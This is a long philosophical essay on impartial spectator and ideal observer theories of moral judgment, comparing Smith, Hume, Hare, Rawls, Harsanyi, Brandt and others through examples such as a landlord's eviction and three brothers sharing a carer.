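If the landlord evicts the tenant because the bank will otherwise take the building, the spectator can share her fear. He is sorry for the tenant but can share little of his resentment, so the eviction has little or no demerit. If she evicts him because she enjoyed watching her brother shout at him and wants to see him humbled, the spectator cannot share her motive at all. He shares much more of the tenant's resentment, and she deserves blame. If she takes pity on the tenant and lets him stay, the spectator shares both her pity and his gratitude. If she lets him stay only because she forgot to send the notice, the tenant may be grateful by mistake, but a spectator who knows what happened won't share his gratitude.

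Two landlords could therefore send identical letters, and only one of them would deserve resentment. Firth's observer also knows people's motives, since he knows every non-moral fact, but Firth doesn't say how much they should affect his reaction. Smith's spectator has to consider them, because he judges partly by whether he shares them. Before the landlord sends her letter, she can ask what is moving her to send it and whether an informed stranger could feel the same. This helps her less if both fear and anger are moving her, which is likely with her brother in the room.

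### From onlookers to a spectator

Smith thought that to judge her own conduct, a person has to become a spectator of herself, and that somebody who grew up entirely alone could not do this. Such a person would think about neither the merits of his own feelings nor the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror for either. Other people's expressions and behaviour provide that mirror. We begin by judging other people, find that they judge us just as freely, and start to look at ourselves as they do. Smith wrote that when he examines his own conduct, he divides himself into two persons, a judge and the person judged.

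The landlord would simply absorb the views of her neighbour, her creditor and her brother if she didn't also wish to deserve approval. Smith's evidence for this wish is how little pleasure mistaken praise gives. He supposed that a woman who wears make-up can take little pride in compliments on her complexion. A man who praises us for something we didn't do is really praising someone else.

The landlord might have the same experience. Her neighbour congratulates her on getting rid of a shirker, but she knows about the child and takes no satisfaction in the praise. If instead she lets the tenant stay and people call her soft, she may be content anyway, because she believes they would think differently if they knew what she knows. She is now judging herself by what better-informed onlookers would think. When she discounts her creditor's opinion because he wants his money, she is imagining onlookers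 who want nothing from her. If she keeps making such corrections, she is imagining an impartial spectator.

Some people do enjoy praise they haven't earned, such as liars who invent adventures to impress their friends. Smith calls them weak and superficial, which comes close to saying that the exceptions don't count. His stronger evidence concerns guilt. He claims that people who had committed terrible crimes have sometimes confessed, though nobody suspected them and they knew they could escape blame and punishment, because they could not bear to deserve everyone's hatred. If Smith is right about why they confessed, they cared more about what they deserved than about what others thought of them.

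Still, wanting to be praiseworthy does not stop us from caring what actual onlookers think. Smith discusses Calas, an innocent man whom the authorities at Toulouse executed for the murder of his son. Just before he died, Calas asked the monk attending him whether even the monk could believe him guilty. Calas had no doubt that he was blameless, but other people's blame still tormented him. Smith concluded that a wise man easily dismisses unearned praise but often suffers badly from unearned blame.

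This account may seem circular. We imagine the spectator because we want to deserve praise, but if deserving praise means having the spectator's approval, we could not have wanted it before we imagined him. Smith can avoid the circle because he also describes the desire as a wish to be what we approve of in other people. The landlord had opinions about other landlords long before she imagined an impartial spectator, and she can want to live up to those opinions. But they came from the society she grew up in, which leaves open whether a spectator built from them can overcome that society's prejudices.

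### What the spectator feels, and how strongly

Smith's spectator imagines himself in each party's situation and feels a fainter version of what he would feel there. He is pleased when his feeling matches the party's own and uncomfortable when it doesn't. He shares some feelings much more readily than others.

The impartial spectator hardly shares bodily feelings. When we read about a siege, we feel some of the starving people's fear, but we don't get hungry. Losing a leg is usually a worse misfortune than losing a lover, yet Smith thought a tragedy about a lost leg would be ridiculous. In the Greek tragedy about Philoctetes, who cries out from the pain of a diseased foot, Smith thought we are moved by the hero's solitude rather than his foot. We sympathize with pain mainly when it comes with danger, and even then we share the fear rather than the pain.

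The spectator is most reluctant to share hatred and resentment. He wants to know the provocation first, and he goes along with the resentment only if the provocation was serious enough that ignoring it would invite more insults. He also wants the angry person to regret that anger is necessary and to treat the offender decently. Smith calls revenge, the excess of resentment, the most detestable of the passions, but he denies that nature has given us any passion that is bad in every degree. He particularly admires people who resent an injury only as much as an impartial spectator would. The spectator is therefore sometimes angry himself, and he is glad to see a fitting punishment carried out.

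The impartial spectator shares kindness, compassion and friendship most readily, because he sympathizes with two people at once. When a landlord's kindness pleases her tenant, the spectator enjoys both her kindness and the tenant's pleasure, and the two feelings don't conflict. Smith called this redoubled sympathy. It makes the spectator so favourable to these feelings that he regards even an over-indulgent father with only a fond sort of pity.

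The spectator sympathizes with people's joy and grief about their own affairs more than with anger but less than with kindness. There is no opponent whose feelings reduce his sympathy, as there is with anger, and no second person whose feelings add to it, as there is with kindness. He sympathizes most easily with small joys and great sorrows. Envy spoils his pleasure when a man suddenly becomes rich, and he mostly laughs at a man who complains that his brother hummed while he was telling a story.

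A judge like this feels many emotions, so he is not dispassionate in the wide sense. He may still be dispassionate in Firth's narrow sense if he would be just as indignant with anyone else who did what the landlord did.

Smith asks for restraint mainly from the people being judged. He traces gentle virtues such as humanity to the bystander's effort to enter into other people's feelings, and self-command to the sufferer's effort to bring his own feelings down. Both must be out of the ordinary to count as virtues, since eating when hungry, for example, is proper but hardly virtuous. We admire a mourner whose grief shows only in swollen eyes and a trembling lip, because we know how hard it is to hold so much back.

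The bystander usually has the opposite difficulty of feeling too little at first, because the trouble is not his and he has to work at imagining it. If he still feels too little when he judges, he will misjudge others by finding their grief excessive. Theorists who want a dispassionate judge worry instead that feeling will distort his verdict. Smith thought that human nature is at its best when we "feel much for others and little for ourselves". To follow this advice, the landlord would need self-command about her debt and sympathy about the child.

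### Why the definition leaves out benevolence

Smith's spectator has some goodwill, which Smith attributes to human nature rather than including it in the spectator's definition. In the first sentence of the book, Smith claims that even selfish people take some interest in how others fare. When two people quarrel, the spectator's sympathy is divided because, as a fellow human being, he is concerned for both. Firth similarly relied on his observer being normal, and Lewis's worry applies to both accounts, since human nature might have been different.

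Smith doesn't add more because he wants to explain why we approve of kindness, and saying that we consult a judge whom we have defined as kind would be a poor explanation. Redoubled sympathy is a better one because it requires only ordinary fellow-feeling.

The omission also affects his verdicts. Campbell's benevolent observer never wants suffering for its own sake, whereas Smith's spectator can share a victim's resentment and rejoice in the punishment. If a father felt almost nothing at the death of his child, and his calm made life easier for everyone, a judge who cared only about welfare might be glad of it, but the spectator would think the father felt too little. Ben-Moshe points out that the spectator does not maximize utility either. He considers what each person's interests mean within that person's own life and compares them from there, rather than merging everybody's desires into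 a single set as if they belonged to one large person.

Sympathy can therefore lead a judge to react even if we don't make him benevolent, but it doesn't guarantee that he will react well. The malicious judge who pictures the tenant's grief and enjoys it may share very little of it, and Smith would say that this judge's sympathy has failed. But Smith also thought that ordinary people have some malice, and used this to explain why they find other people's small annoyances funny. A spectator who is human in other respects might have a little malice too.

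### The near and the likeable

One objection to judging by sympathy is that we feel most for ourselves and those close to us. In an example that AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide* mentions, Smith compared how we would feel about losing a little finger in the morning with how we would feel on hearing of a terrible earthquake on the other side of the world. Most people would probably be more upset about the finger, so if moral judgments simply followed the strength of such feelings, the finger would matter more.

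Smith thinks we correct our view of our own interests by seeing them through the eyes of a third person, the impartial spectator. To him, the ruin of a city is a far greater loss than a finger, even when the finger is ours. As Ben-Moshe explains, this standpoint humbles our self-love, because we see that each of us is only "one of the multitude". The spectator can correct our view because he is not near to any of the people he judges.

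The spectator also doesn't have to feel everything afresh. Smith says that general rules drawn from past experience correct our feelings of the moment, when he discusses the stranger whose father has just died. A spectator who is tired, or who has just heard a very moving account from one side, can use such rules to correct himself.

Likeability is harder to deal with, because a spectator with no ties to anyone can still find one person more appealing than another. Smith noticed that the more patient and gentle a victim is, the angrier we become with whoever hurt him. We sympathize less with victims who complain, and with the newly rich, whom we envy.

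The tenant might be rude and tedious, and the landlord delightful. If the tenant's rudeness began at his child's funeral, the spectator, who is supposed to be well informed, will make allowances once he knows this. But if the tenant was always rude, the spectator may know everything about him, have nothing to gain, and still feel less sympathy for him than for a charming man in the same trouble.

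Smith would have trouble calling it a bias when a spectator feels less for a rude tenant than for a pleasant one with the same losses. He holds that we count passions as decent or indecent in proportion to how far people are disposed to sympathize with them, so he can't easily appeal to a standard beyond what spectators share. He could describe a better spectator, one who isn't affected by charm and feels equally for both tenants. But being informed and unconnected to the tenants doesn't by itself make a spectator feel this way, so Smith would have to add the trait to suit an idea of fairness that didn't come from sympathy.

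## Equal sympathy with everyone, from Hume to the utilitarian spectator

Smith's trouble with likeable people is part of a wider problem, because anything that brings a person closer to us strengthens our sympathy with them. Hume addressed this problem nearly twenty years before Smith published, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He thought that ordinary people correct for the unevenness of their sympathy when they judge one another's characters, even when their feelings don't change to match, and he didn't look for a judge whose sympathy was even. Later philosophers imagined a spectator who gives everyone's feelings equal weight, and critics have objected that he forgets those feelings belong to different people.

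### How a character pleases a stranger

Hume compared people to strings "equally wound up", where the motion of one sets the others moving. He thought that we never perceive another person's feelings directly but infer them from their causes or effects. At a serious operation, he wrote, the sight of irons being heated and bandages laid out in order would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun.

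Sayre-McCord explains how sympathy works in Hume's theory. Hume believed that the idea of a pain differs from a pain only in being less vivid. If a spectator thinks of the person in pain as near him or like him, his idea of the pain takes on some of the vividness of his awareness of himself and becomes an actual pain. Sayre-McCord finds this theory of ideas implausible, but he points out that Hume's ethics requires only that thinking about other people's pleasures and pains often pleases or pains us.

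Hume thought that a faint idea of someone else's suffering can increase our own enjoyment. A man safe on shore may enjoy his safety more when he sees a ship in trouble far offshore, because he compares his situation with the sailors'. But if the ship comes close enough for him to see their faces and hear their cries, Hume thought, nobody is savage enough to keep enjoying the contrast.

Hume modelled the step from sympathy to approval on pride. A man is proud of a house if it pleases him and belongs to him, and he would feel no pride if either condition were missing. Similarly, suppose a nurse's patience comforts the people on her ward. Their comfort pleases us through sympathy, and since the patience is hers, our pleasure gives rise to a faint kind of love for her, which is moral approval. A creditor may also like her because she has always paid him on time, but that isn't moral approval,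 since his pleasure comes from his own interest.

Hume holds that we morally approve only of lasting traits, and that a single action matters only as a sign of one. A trait is a virtue if it is useful or agreeable to the person who has it or to other people. His judge of the eviction would therefore ask what sort of person evicts a bereaved tenant, and how that sort of person usually affects herself and those around her.

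The landlord's legal right makes the question harder. Hume wrote that an act of generosity helps some particular person, but a single act of justice, taken by itself, may do more harm than good. Judges "take from a poor man to give to a rich", and in many cases the opposite decision would have been more humane. He thought we approve of justice because the whole system of law benefits society, and we sympathize with society's interests. A follower of Hume could therefore pity the tenant and still approve of a landlord who holds people to their agreements. But Hume also admitted that particular things move the imagination more than general ones, so the tenant's grief will usually affect us more than the benefits of contract law.

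### The general point of view

Hume himself raised an objection to the view that moral esteem comes from sympathy. We sympathize more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we think equally well of the same qualities in China and in England. If our esteem doesn't vary with our sympathy, it seems that it must come from something else.

Hume replied that we correct for our position. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look from nearby. Likewise, a man may feel fonder of his own hard-working servant than of Marcus Brutus, whom he has only read about, without thinking the servant more admirable. He knows he would admire Brutus far more than the servant if he had known them equally well.

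People make these corrections because they need to talk to one another. Each person stands in a different relation to everybody else, and these relations keep changing. The landlord's neighbour, creditor and brother couldn't discuss whether she is a hard woman if each meant only that she had been hard on *him*. They need a standpoint they can all adopt, and Hume thought the most convenient one is sympathy with the people who deal with the person they are judging.

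He called these people her "narrow circle". As Sayre-McCord explains, its size depends on the trait. We judge someone as a mother mainly by how she affects her family, and someone as a statesman by how he affects a whole country. We also judge a trait by its usual effects and ignore accidents. Hume held that "virtue in rags is still virtue", so a generous man is still virtuous in a dungeon, where he can't help anyone.

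Hume's general point of view therefore removes the effects of the judge's own position without giving equal weight to everyone in the world. In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume wrote that we estimate a statesman by what he does for his own country, "without regard to the prejudice which he brings on its enemies". He thought nature had wisely made people care most about those near them, since their affections would otherwise have no definite object and achieve little. This explains why a statesman should attend to his own country, but it explains less well why a judge should ignore the ruin of a neighbouring country when assessing him.

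Hume counted wit and an easy manner among the virtues because they are immediately agreeable to other people. From the general point of view, then, he could say that the charming tenant is, in a small way, a better man than the rude one, and that the spectator who warms to him is not making a mistake. But it doesn't follow that losing his home would be worse for him than for the rude tenant, and Hume's account of character offers little help in comparing the two losses.

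### Judgments that feelings do not follow

Hume admitted that the correction often fails to change our feelings. He wrote that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language where the sentiments won't change. People seldom love what is far away and does them no good, and they seldom forgive someone who opposes their interests, however justified he may be. They say that reason requires them to be impartial but that their passions don't readily follow it.

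Hume explained the gap by saying that a feeling in the imagination is enough to influence our taste, but it has to touch the heart before it controls what we do. A badly planned house may displease him on the owner's behalf, though he would not give a shilling to rebuild it. He may find an enemy's fortifications beautiful because they are strong, and still wish that somebody would knock them down.

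Hume said that when we blame an ancient crime as much as one committed nearby last week, we mean that we know the ancient crime would disturb us just as much if it were equally near. A judgment corrected for distance is therefore partly a claim about how we would feel in another position. That claim can be true even if we feel very little, as most of us do when we condemn a Roman emperor.

This seems to allow for an unfeeling judge who makes every correction by predicting how other people would react up close. She would do better than the rest of us in one respect, because she would have no fondness for her own servant that might tempt her to rank him above Brutus.

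But her corrections would be about other people's feelings, just as Broad's listener is describing other people's tastes when he correctly reports that jazz is popular. In the *Enquiry*, Hume says that anyone entirely unmoved by happiness and misery must be equally indifferent to virtue and vice. He doubted that any human being is so cold, and thought that nobody out walking would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. He requires very little feeling, since even a "cool preference" for the beneficial character over the harmful one would count.

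Hume's position therefore allows a judge to lack the appropriate feeling on a particular occasion, as long as the judge could feel it under other conditions. The person who coolly condemns the Roman emperor could be horrified if he saw the victims. The judge who only predicts reactions could not be horrified even then, so nothing in her own make-up would explain why she counts cruelty against a man rather than in his favour. Hume also would not have credited the first person's judgment to reason alone, since he thought that what people call reason in such cases is one of the calm passions.

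A malicious judge would be worse than a cold one. Hume recalls Timon, the Athenian known for hating mankind, who embraced the young Alcibiades because he foresaw that Alcibiades would bring disaster on the city. A purely malicious judge would approve of whatever harmed people and disapprove of whatever helped them. Taking the general point of view would not improve her, because she would consider the same narrow circle as everyone else and enjoy its suffering. Hume thought that perhaps no human being has ever felt such pure malice, and his theory, like Firth's, relies on its being rare.

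Even in ordinary people, a corrected judgment has less effect because feeling lags behind it. The landlord might sincerely agree that a bereaved stranger across the city deserves as much mercy as her own tenant, yet do nothing for him. Hume says that our general moral distinctions have some influence on us and are at least sufficient for conversation, sermons, plays and teaching. That is enough for a judge who only gives verdicts, but not for someone who has to act on them.

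### What Hume and Smith disagree about

Hume and Smith both explain moral judgment by what people would approve of from a privileged standpoint, and both think that approval depends on sympathy. But they disagree about which feelings the spectator shares and what his approval consists of.

On Sayre-McCord's reading, Hume's account only requires sympathy to pass on pleasure or pain. If a nurse's patient feels relief, the spectator must feel something pleasant, but not necessarily relief. Smith's spectator must feel relief too, because Smith thinks approving is noticing that the spectator's feeling matches the patient's. Hume thinks approving is feeling a mild love for someone because they have a trait that benefits people.

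Suppose a widower has set a place at the table for his wife every evening for ten years. Smith's spectator imagines losing a wife and asks whether he can go along with grief that lasts so long. Hume's judge asks how such a disposition affects the man and the people who eat with him. He may think it a fault if it makes the man miserable and his children dread coming to dinner, even though the grief is easy to understand. He may approve if it belongs to a loving character that has done the family good for forty years. Smith's spectator might reach the same verdict in either case, but he would base it on the grief and the loss rather than on how the disposition affects the man and his family.

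Sayre-McCord thinks Hume's more complicated account has the advantage of explaining why we always approve of a person *for* something, even though we can feel cheerful for no reason. Hume traces approval to a pleasing trait and its connection with the person, so it always makes sense to ask what we approve of her for.

Smith objected that if usefulness were the source of our approval, our only reason to praise a man would be the one we have for commending a chest of drawers. Hume had anticipated something like this in a note to the *Enquiry*, where he wrote that useful objects aren't virtuous because our feelings about useful people also include affection and esteem. That distinguishes useful people from useful objects, but it doesn't address Smith's further claim that we usually notice how useful a quality is only after we have approved of it.

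The disagreement affects how easily we can turn either man's spectator into a utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. *Sentiments and Spectators* argues that Smith deliberately rejected this standard and that his spectator's approvals don't fit it. Hume didn't add up everyone's happiness either, because he looked only at the narrow circle. But he traced approval to the pleasure a trait causes. If a spectator sympathized equally with everybody, we would naturally expect his approval to be strongest for whatever pleased people most.

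### Mill's spectator and Hare's archangel

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill required a person choosing between his own happiness and other people's to be as strictly impartial as "a disinterested and benevolent spectator". Mill had already argued that happiness is the standard, and he used the spectator only to show how much happiness a person may claim for himself. The spectator's approval doesn't make anything right. Like Campbell's observer, the spectator wishes people well but need not share their feelings.

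In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare gave a much larger role to a similar figure, an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. The archangel considers what everyone affected by an act wants and how strongly they want it, and works out which act he can accept whichever of those people he might be.

Hare illustrated the reasoning with a driver who wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. If the driver judges that he ought to move it, he must accept the same judgment for an identical case in which he is the cyclist. Hare argued that the driver can't fully know what it is like for the cyclist to want the bicycle left alone unless he now wants, just as strongly, that it be left alone in the case where he is the cyclist. The driver therefore has both desires, and he can settle the conflict as he would any other between his own desires, by letting the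 stronger prevail. If the cyclist minds only a little, the driver should move the bicycle.

The archangel does this for everyone at once, and favours whatever satisfies people's desires most overall. Hare knew that people rarely have the time or the honesty to reason like this. He thought they should usually follow fairly simple rules, which they can choose by thinking like an archangel when they are calm and well informed.

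The weakest step in Hare's argument is the claim that knowing another person's desire gives one an equally strong desire of one's own. A sober woman may know exactly how badly she would want a drink if she became an alcoholic, yet want now that nobody should give her one. Hare could reply that she knows this only in words and has not fully imagined it. But then fully imagining a desire seems to require coming to share it, and a malicious judge who pictures the tenant's wish to stay and hopes he has to go would, by definition, not have fully imagined that wish.

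### Rawls's objection and Harsanyi's chooser

The American political philosopher John Rawls thought that the way a perfectly sympathetic spectator leads to utilitarianism shows what is wrong with it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described a spectator who identifies with everyone's desires as if they were his own, combines them into a single system and satisfies as much of it as he can. A sensible person manages her own life this way. She puts up with an hour at the dentist because she herself will be free of toothache next month. But when the same method is applied to a society, one person may bear the pain while another gets the benefit.

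Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The spectator has in effect fused many people into one, so a loss to one of them looks like a loss he accepts in return for a benefit to himself. Hare's archangel seems open to this charge, because he turns a conflict between people into a conflict between his own desires. A utilitarian can answer that the archangel knows they are different people, and that being impartial means giving equal weight to their equal desires. Rawls would say that this treats them impersonally rather than impartially.

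According to *Sentiments and Spectators*, Rawls also helped give Smith his reputation as a utilitarian, though Rawls recognized that what a spectator approves of depends on which traits we give the spectator.

The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion without relying on goodwill. In papers published in 1953 and 1955, he imagined someone choosing between societies, knowing he is equally likely to become any member of the one he picks, with that member's tastes and circumstances. If this chooser is rational about risk, he will pick the society with the highest average well-being, even if he cares only about himself. He must judge how good each life is for the person living it, which requires some of the imagination that Smith and Firth ask for. But he needn't share anyone's feelings, because not knowing who he will be makes him take everyone's interests into account.

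### Three brothers and one carer

An invented example shows how these judges differ. Three elderly brothers live together and can afford one carer. Two of them can still walk, and the third is bedridden. Under plan A, the carer drives the first two wherever they like and looks in briefly on the third. Under plan B, she divides her time equally among all three. Suppose we can measure how well the next year would go for each brother under each plan.

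| | First brother | Second brother | Third brother | Sum | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 7 | 1 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 6 |

A spectator who adds up everyone's well-being prefers plan A, by 21 to 18. Harsanyi's chooser also prefers plan A, because a two-in-three chance of getting 10 and a one-in-three chance of getting 1 average out to 7, while plan B guarantees 6. The sum and the average must favor the same plan here because both plans concern the same three people, but they can disagree when one option would bring more people into existence. A judge who gives priority to the worst off prefers plan B, since its lowest figure is 6 and plan A's is 1.

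Harsanyi's chooser might seem reckless to risk the bedridden brother's year for one extra point on average. Suppose he is more cautious and values a year at the square root of its score, so that each additional point matters less to him than the one before. Plan A is then worth about 2.44 to him on average and plan B about 2.45, so he narrowly prefers plan B. Harsanyi would reply that the numbers in his argument already take the chooser's attitude to risk into account. If 10, 10 and 1 are numbers of that kind, plan A wins.

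Rawls designed a different choice, in which people don't know who they will be or what the odds are. He argued that they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. He meant this for choosing principles for a society's main institutions, not a carer's timetable, but the same caution would favour plan B.

These calculations don't fully answer the third brother's complaint that nobody offered him a gamble. He was always going to be the one in bed, so it doesn't console him that someone who might have been any of the three would have accepted the risk.

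### Whether sympathy has to add

A perfectly sympathetic spectator shares the feelings of all three brothers, but it doesn't follow that he must add them. If he did, plan A would give him 21 units of borrowed well-being and plan B only 18, so he would presumably approve of plan A. The idea that he adds them is especially attractive if, as Hume held, approval comes from sympathetic pleasure.

But feelings don't generally merge just because one person has them all. If a woman's elder son gets married on the day her younger son goes to prison, she is happy for one and wretched about the other, rather than mildly pleased. A better wedding would not make the prison sentence matter less to her. Sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to well-being either. Smith thought we share small joys and great sorrows most readily, so his spectator might feel the bedridden brother's 1 more keenly than both of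 the other brothers' 10s.

Ben-Moshe answers Rawls by pointing out that Smith's spectator compares people's interests without merging them. In the case of the brothers, the spectator would see that the third brother would lose 5 points if plan A were chosen over plan B, which is more than the 4 points each of the others would lose if plan B were chosen instead.

This comparison keeps the brothers separate, and it can favour plan B without giving special weight to whoever is worst off. If plan B gave each brother only 4 points, the third would gain 3 and the others would lose 6 each. Comparing the losses one at a time would then favour plan A, even though plan A would leave the third brother worst off.

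The comparison also has the drawback of ignoring how many people each plan helps. If plan A helped a thousand people as much as it helps the two brothers, the third brother's loss would still be the largest single loss, so a spectator who refused to add at all would have to choose plan B. Ben-Moshe's reply shows that a sympathetic judge need not treat many people as one, but it leaves open how much the number of people should count.

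Smith himself sometimes refused to add up gains and losses across people. He held that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the theft would help the poor man much more than it hurt the rich man. But theft wrongs somebody, and it isn't obvious that a timetable does. Smith's spectator would want to know how the brothers chose it. If the two who can walk drew up plan A while the third was asleep, the spectator will resent it on his behalf. If, with all the numbers the same, the third brother suggested it himself so that the others could get out of the house while they still could, the spectator will share both his kindness and their gratitude.

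## Whether ideal judges would agree and why their verdicts should bind us

A spectator who adds up the three brothers' well-being prefers plan A, and one who gives priority to the worst off prefers plan B, though both may know every fact about the brothers and favour none of them. This is awkward for Firth, because on his analysis, if ideal observers disagree about a plan, it is neither right nor wrong.

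Firth hoped that observers with all six of his traits would react alike. The traits don't guarantee this by definition, since two observers could have them all and still start from different likes and dislikes. Whether the hope is reasonable depends on human psychology, and people who knew the same facts, pictured them equally vividly and had no favourites might or might not come to feel the same about a case.

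### Brandt's objection and Carson's compromise

In *The Definition of an "Ideal Observer" Theory in Ethics* (1955), Brandt argued that equally ideal observers could still disagree, and he proposed a relativist version of the theory that allows for this. He knew of a possible example from his fieldwork among the Hopi people of Arizona. Hopi children caught small birds and played with them so roughly that the birds usually died, and the adults he spoke to didn't object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain their attitude, such as that birds feel little pain, but found none. If he was right, he and the adults agreed about the facts but reacted to them differently.

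Firth could answer that the Hopi adults had never vividly imagined the game from the bird's point of view. Perhaps they would have stopped it if they had. But plenty of people who fish for sport have thought about what the hook does to the fish and still go fishing, so it is hard to be confident that imagination would lead everyone to agree.

On a simple relativist version of the theory, "the game is wrong" is only about how the speaker would react if she acquired the ideal traits and otherwise kept her own psychology. A visitor who calls the game wrong and a Hopi father who calls it harmless could therefore both be right. Each could still be mistaken, just as the landlord's brother is wrong about the eviction if he would change his mind once he had calmed down and heard about the child. But this version implies that the visitor and the father aren't contradicting each other, even though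 they think they are.

Thomas Carson defended a position between the two in *The Status of Morality* (1984). In a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, he points out that ideal observers might agree about some moral issues and not others, in which case there would be an objectively correct view on "some, but not all, moral questions". For example, they might all condemn torturing a child for fun but disagree about the brothers' carer.

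How much these gaps matter depends on the theory's purpose. Ben-Moshe, following Carson, notes that Firth used the observer mainly to explain what moral words mean, while Brandt, in his *Ethical Theory* (1959), used it mainly as a standard for correct moral judgments. A standard can leave some cases open. Gaps are harder to accept in an account of meaning, because when the bedridden brother calls plan A unfair, he doesn't seem to mean something that a single dissenting observer would make false.

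### Whether removing emotion removes disagreement

A dispassionate judge is appealing partly because emotions seem to set people against one another. Some disagreements do disappear when an emotion is removed. If the judge in the reservoir case stopped being irritated by the engineer, she might agree with her colleagues about the plan.

The disagreement about the carer would remain, because neither spectator needs to be upset. They can calmly want different things, one that the brothers have as much well-being as possible between them, the other that nobody has very little. Brandt's example may be similar. A Hopi father could watch the children with no particular feeling, and someone else could object out of a settled conviction that animals shouldn't suffer for amusement.

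Taking away the calm desires as well would end the disagreement, but only because the judges would no longer have any views.

Emotions also produce some of the agreement we already have. Most people who see a man kick a chained dog are horrified, whatever their theory about animals. If they had only their theories and not the horror, they would probably agree less. Making judges dispassionate therefore removes one source of disagreement, but possibly a source of agreement too.

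A theorist can always secure agreement by specifying more of the judge's psychology. Campbell's benevolent observers would differ less than Firth's because they care only about welfare for its own sake, and they would hardly differ at all if he also specified how they weigh one person's welfare against another's. But observers who cared only about the number of blades of grass in Mongolia would agree just as well, so agreement that a theorist produces by stipulating the judges' psychology is no evidence for their verdict.

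### From a society's spectator to a universal one

The risk of disagreement is more obvious for Smith's spectator, because people build him from the reactions of those around them. Smith accepted some of the resulting variation. He wrote that manners esteemed as polite in Russia would seem barbarous at the French court, and that spending that would look miserly in a Polish nobleman would look extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. He added that each nation's manners are, on the whole, those most suitable to its situation, so he was defending some of these differences as well as reporting them.

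The same reasoning would be alarming if it applied to slavery. A spectator raised in a slaveholding society might know all the details of a dispute between two slaveholders and be perfectly fair to both, yet never think to imagine the dispute from the position of the slave they are fighting over.

Ben-Moshe responds by distinguishing two spectators. A *societal* spectator corrects ignorance and self-interest but may keep the prejudices of his society. A *universal* spectator takes account of everyone an act affects, whichever society they belong to. Ben-Moshe finds support in a passage from earlier editions of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, where Smith calls the spectator "merely a man in general" and the representative of mankind. The universal spectator leaves local standards such as French manners and Polish hospitality in place, and overrules a society's standards only when they disregard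 somebody's interests and point of view. Ben-Moshe regards this as a version of Carson's intermediate position.

He also explains how a slaveholder could get from one spectator to the other:

1. He learns more about the people he has enslaved, and imagines himself in their situation.
2. His idea of a fair bystander begins to change, so that their interests count for something.
3. This makes it easier for him to imagine being one of them, and not just being himself in their place.
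4. He comes to see their interests and perspectives as equal to his own.

His example is John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton attacked common excuses for the trade. People told him that Africans felt no natural affection and commonly sold their own children, and he answered that he had never heard of a single instance. He had often slept alone in African towns, in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door, which no sensible person would have tried in London. He also asked readers to imagine what he had seen. After describing how a sailor threw a crying baby overboard because it disturbed his sleep, he wrote that any mother with an infant in her arms would pity the Africans.

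Newton's essay fits Ben-Moshe's account well, but Newton's life fits it less neatly. After converting to Christianity in 1748, he commanded slave ships for several years. He was surrounded by the facts he later thought decisive, and he could hear the people in the hold. Information and opportunities for sympathy may be necessary for a change like his, but he had both for a long time without changing. Ben-Moshe claims only that the account describes a possible path, which some people may never take.

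We can also ask why the slaveholder *ought* to extend his impartiality to his slaves. Ben-Moshe assumes only that even slaveholders think they should be impartial among themselves, and he treats the wider scope as something people gradually achieve. It would be circular to assume from the start that morality requires impartiality towards everyone. But a person can be fair to the members of his club without being committed to fairness towards non-members. Samuel Fleischacker, an interpreter of Smith whom Ben-Moshe cites, supplies part of the answer. The slaveholder excludes his slaves because he has false beliefs about them, and he holds those beliefs because they suit him. He would already reject a judgment formed that way in a dispute between two planters. A slaveholder who had no false beliefs and simply didn't care about people outside his circle would be harder to answer.

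Sympathy has an obvious advantage here because it helps a person notice someone whom his society ignores, but it works only on those he tries to imagine. Firth's observer already knows about the people in the hold and vividly pictures their terror. But if "dispassionate" is read narrowly, he might still despise them as a group.

Even the universal spectator may not settle Brandt's case, because a representative of mankind takes up the position of every human being the game affects, but not that of the birds. A spectator could sympathize with the birds, since sympathy isn't restricted to our own species. But Ben-Moshe's argument for including everyone starts from the fairness that people expect from one another, so it may not extend to birds.

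The economist James Konow (2009), in *Adam Smith and Moral Knowledge*, also reads Smith as a universalist on the whole. He cites Amartya Sen's distinction between closed impartiality, which draws only on the views of a group's own members, and open impartiality, which draws on outsiders' views too. Sen places Smith on the open side. Konow suggests treating universalism as a matter of degree and measuring it by how far people from different societies agree about particular cases, which experiments can help determine.

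Ben-Moshe thinks making room for local virtues is a substantial advantage over Firth. The advantage seems smaller to me than he suggests, because a single observer can also take account of local differences. If a blunt remark humiliates a guest in Paris and amuses one in Moscow, Firth's observer knows this and can disapprove of the remark only in Paris.

### How far real third parties agree

Ideal observers can't be studied directly, but economists have studied ordinary people who judge a case in which they have no stake. *Equity versus Equality* (Konow, Saijo and Akai, 2016) reports an experiment with 432 students in Los Angeles and Osaka. Some students prepared letters for mailing and earned a fixed amount for each letter. The experimenters then paired fast workers with slow ones and pooled each pair's earnings. In one version, a third student, the spectator, divided the money. The spectator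 knew how many letters each worker had prepared but not who the workers were, and received the same fee whatever the division. There were 48 spectators, half in each city.

Suppose one worker prepared 30 letters and the other 10, and together they earned 40 dollars. A spectator who favours equality gives each worker 20 dollars. One who favours what the experimenters call equity, or reward in proportion to contribution, gives the first worker 30 dollars and the second 10. Many earlier studies had suggested that Americans would prefer equity and Japanese people equality. Konow and colleagues found instead that the spectators in both countries favoured equity exclusively.

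People who divided money between themselves and a partner, by contrast, moved towards equal shares, and moved further if they had met the partner face to face. Konow, Saijo and Akai (2020), in the version of the study published under the same title, concluded that well-informed people largely agree about which rules are fair, but that the groups they studied differ in how willing they are to act on them.

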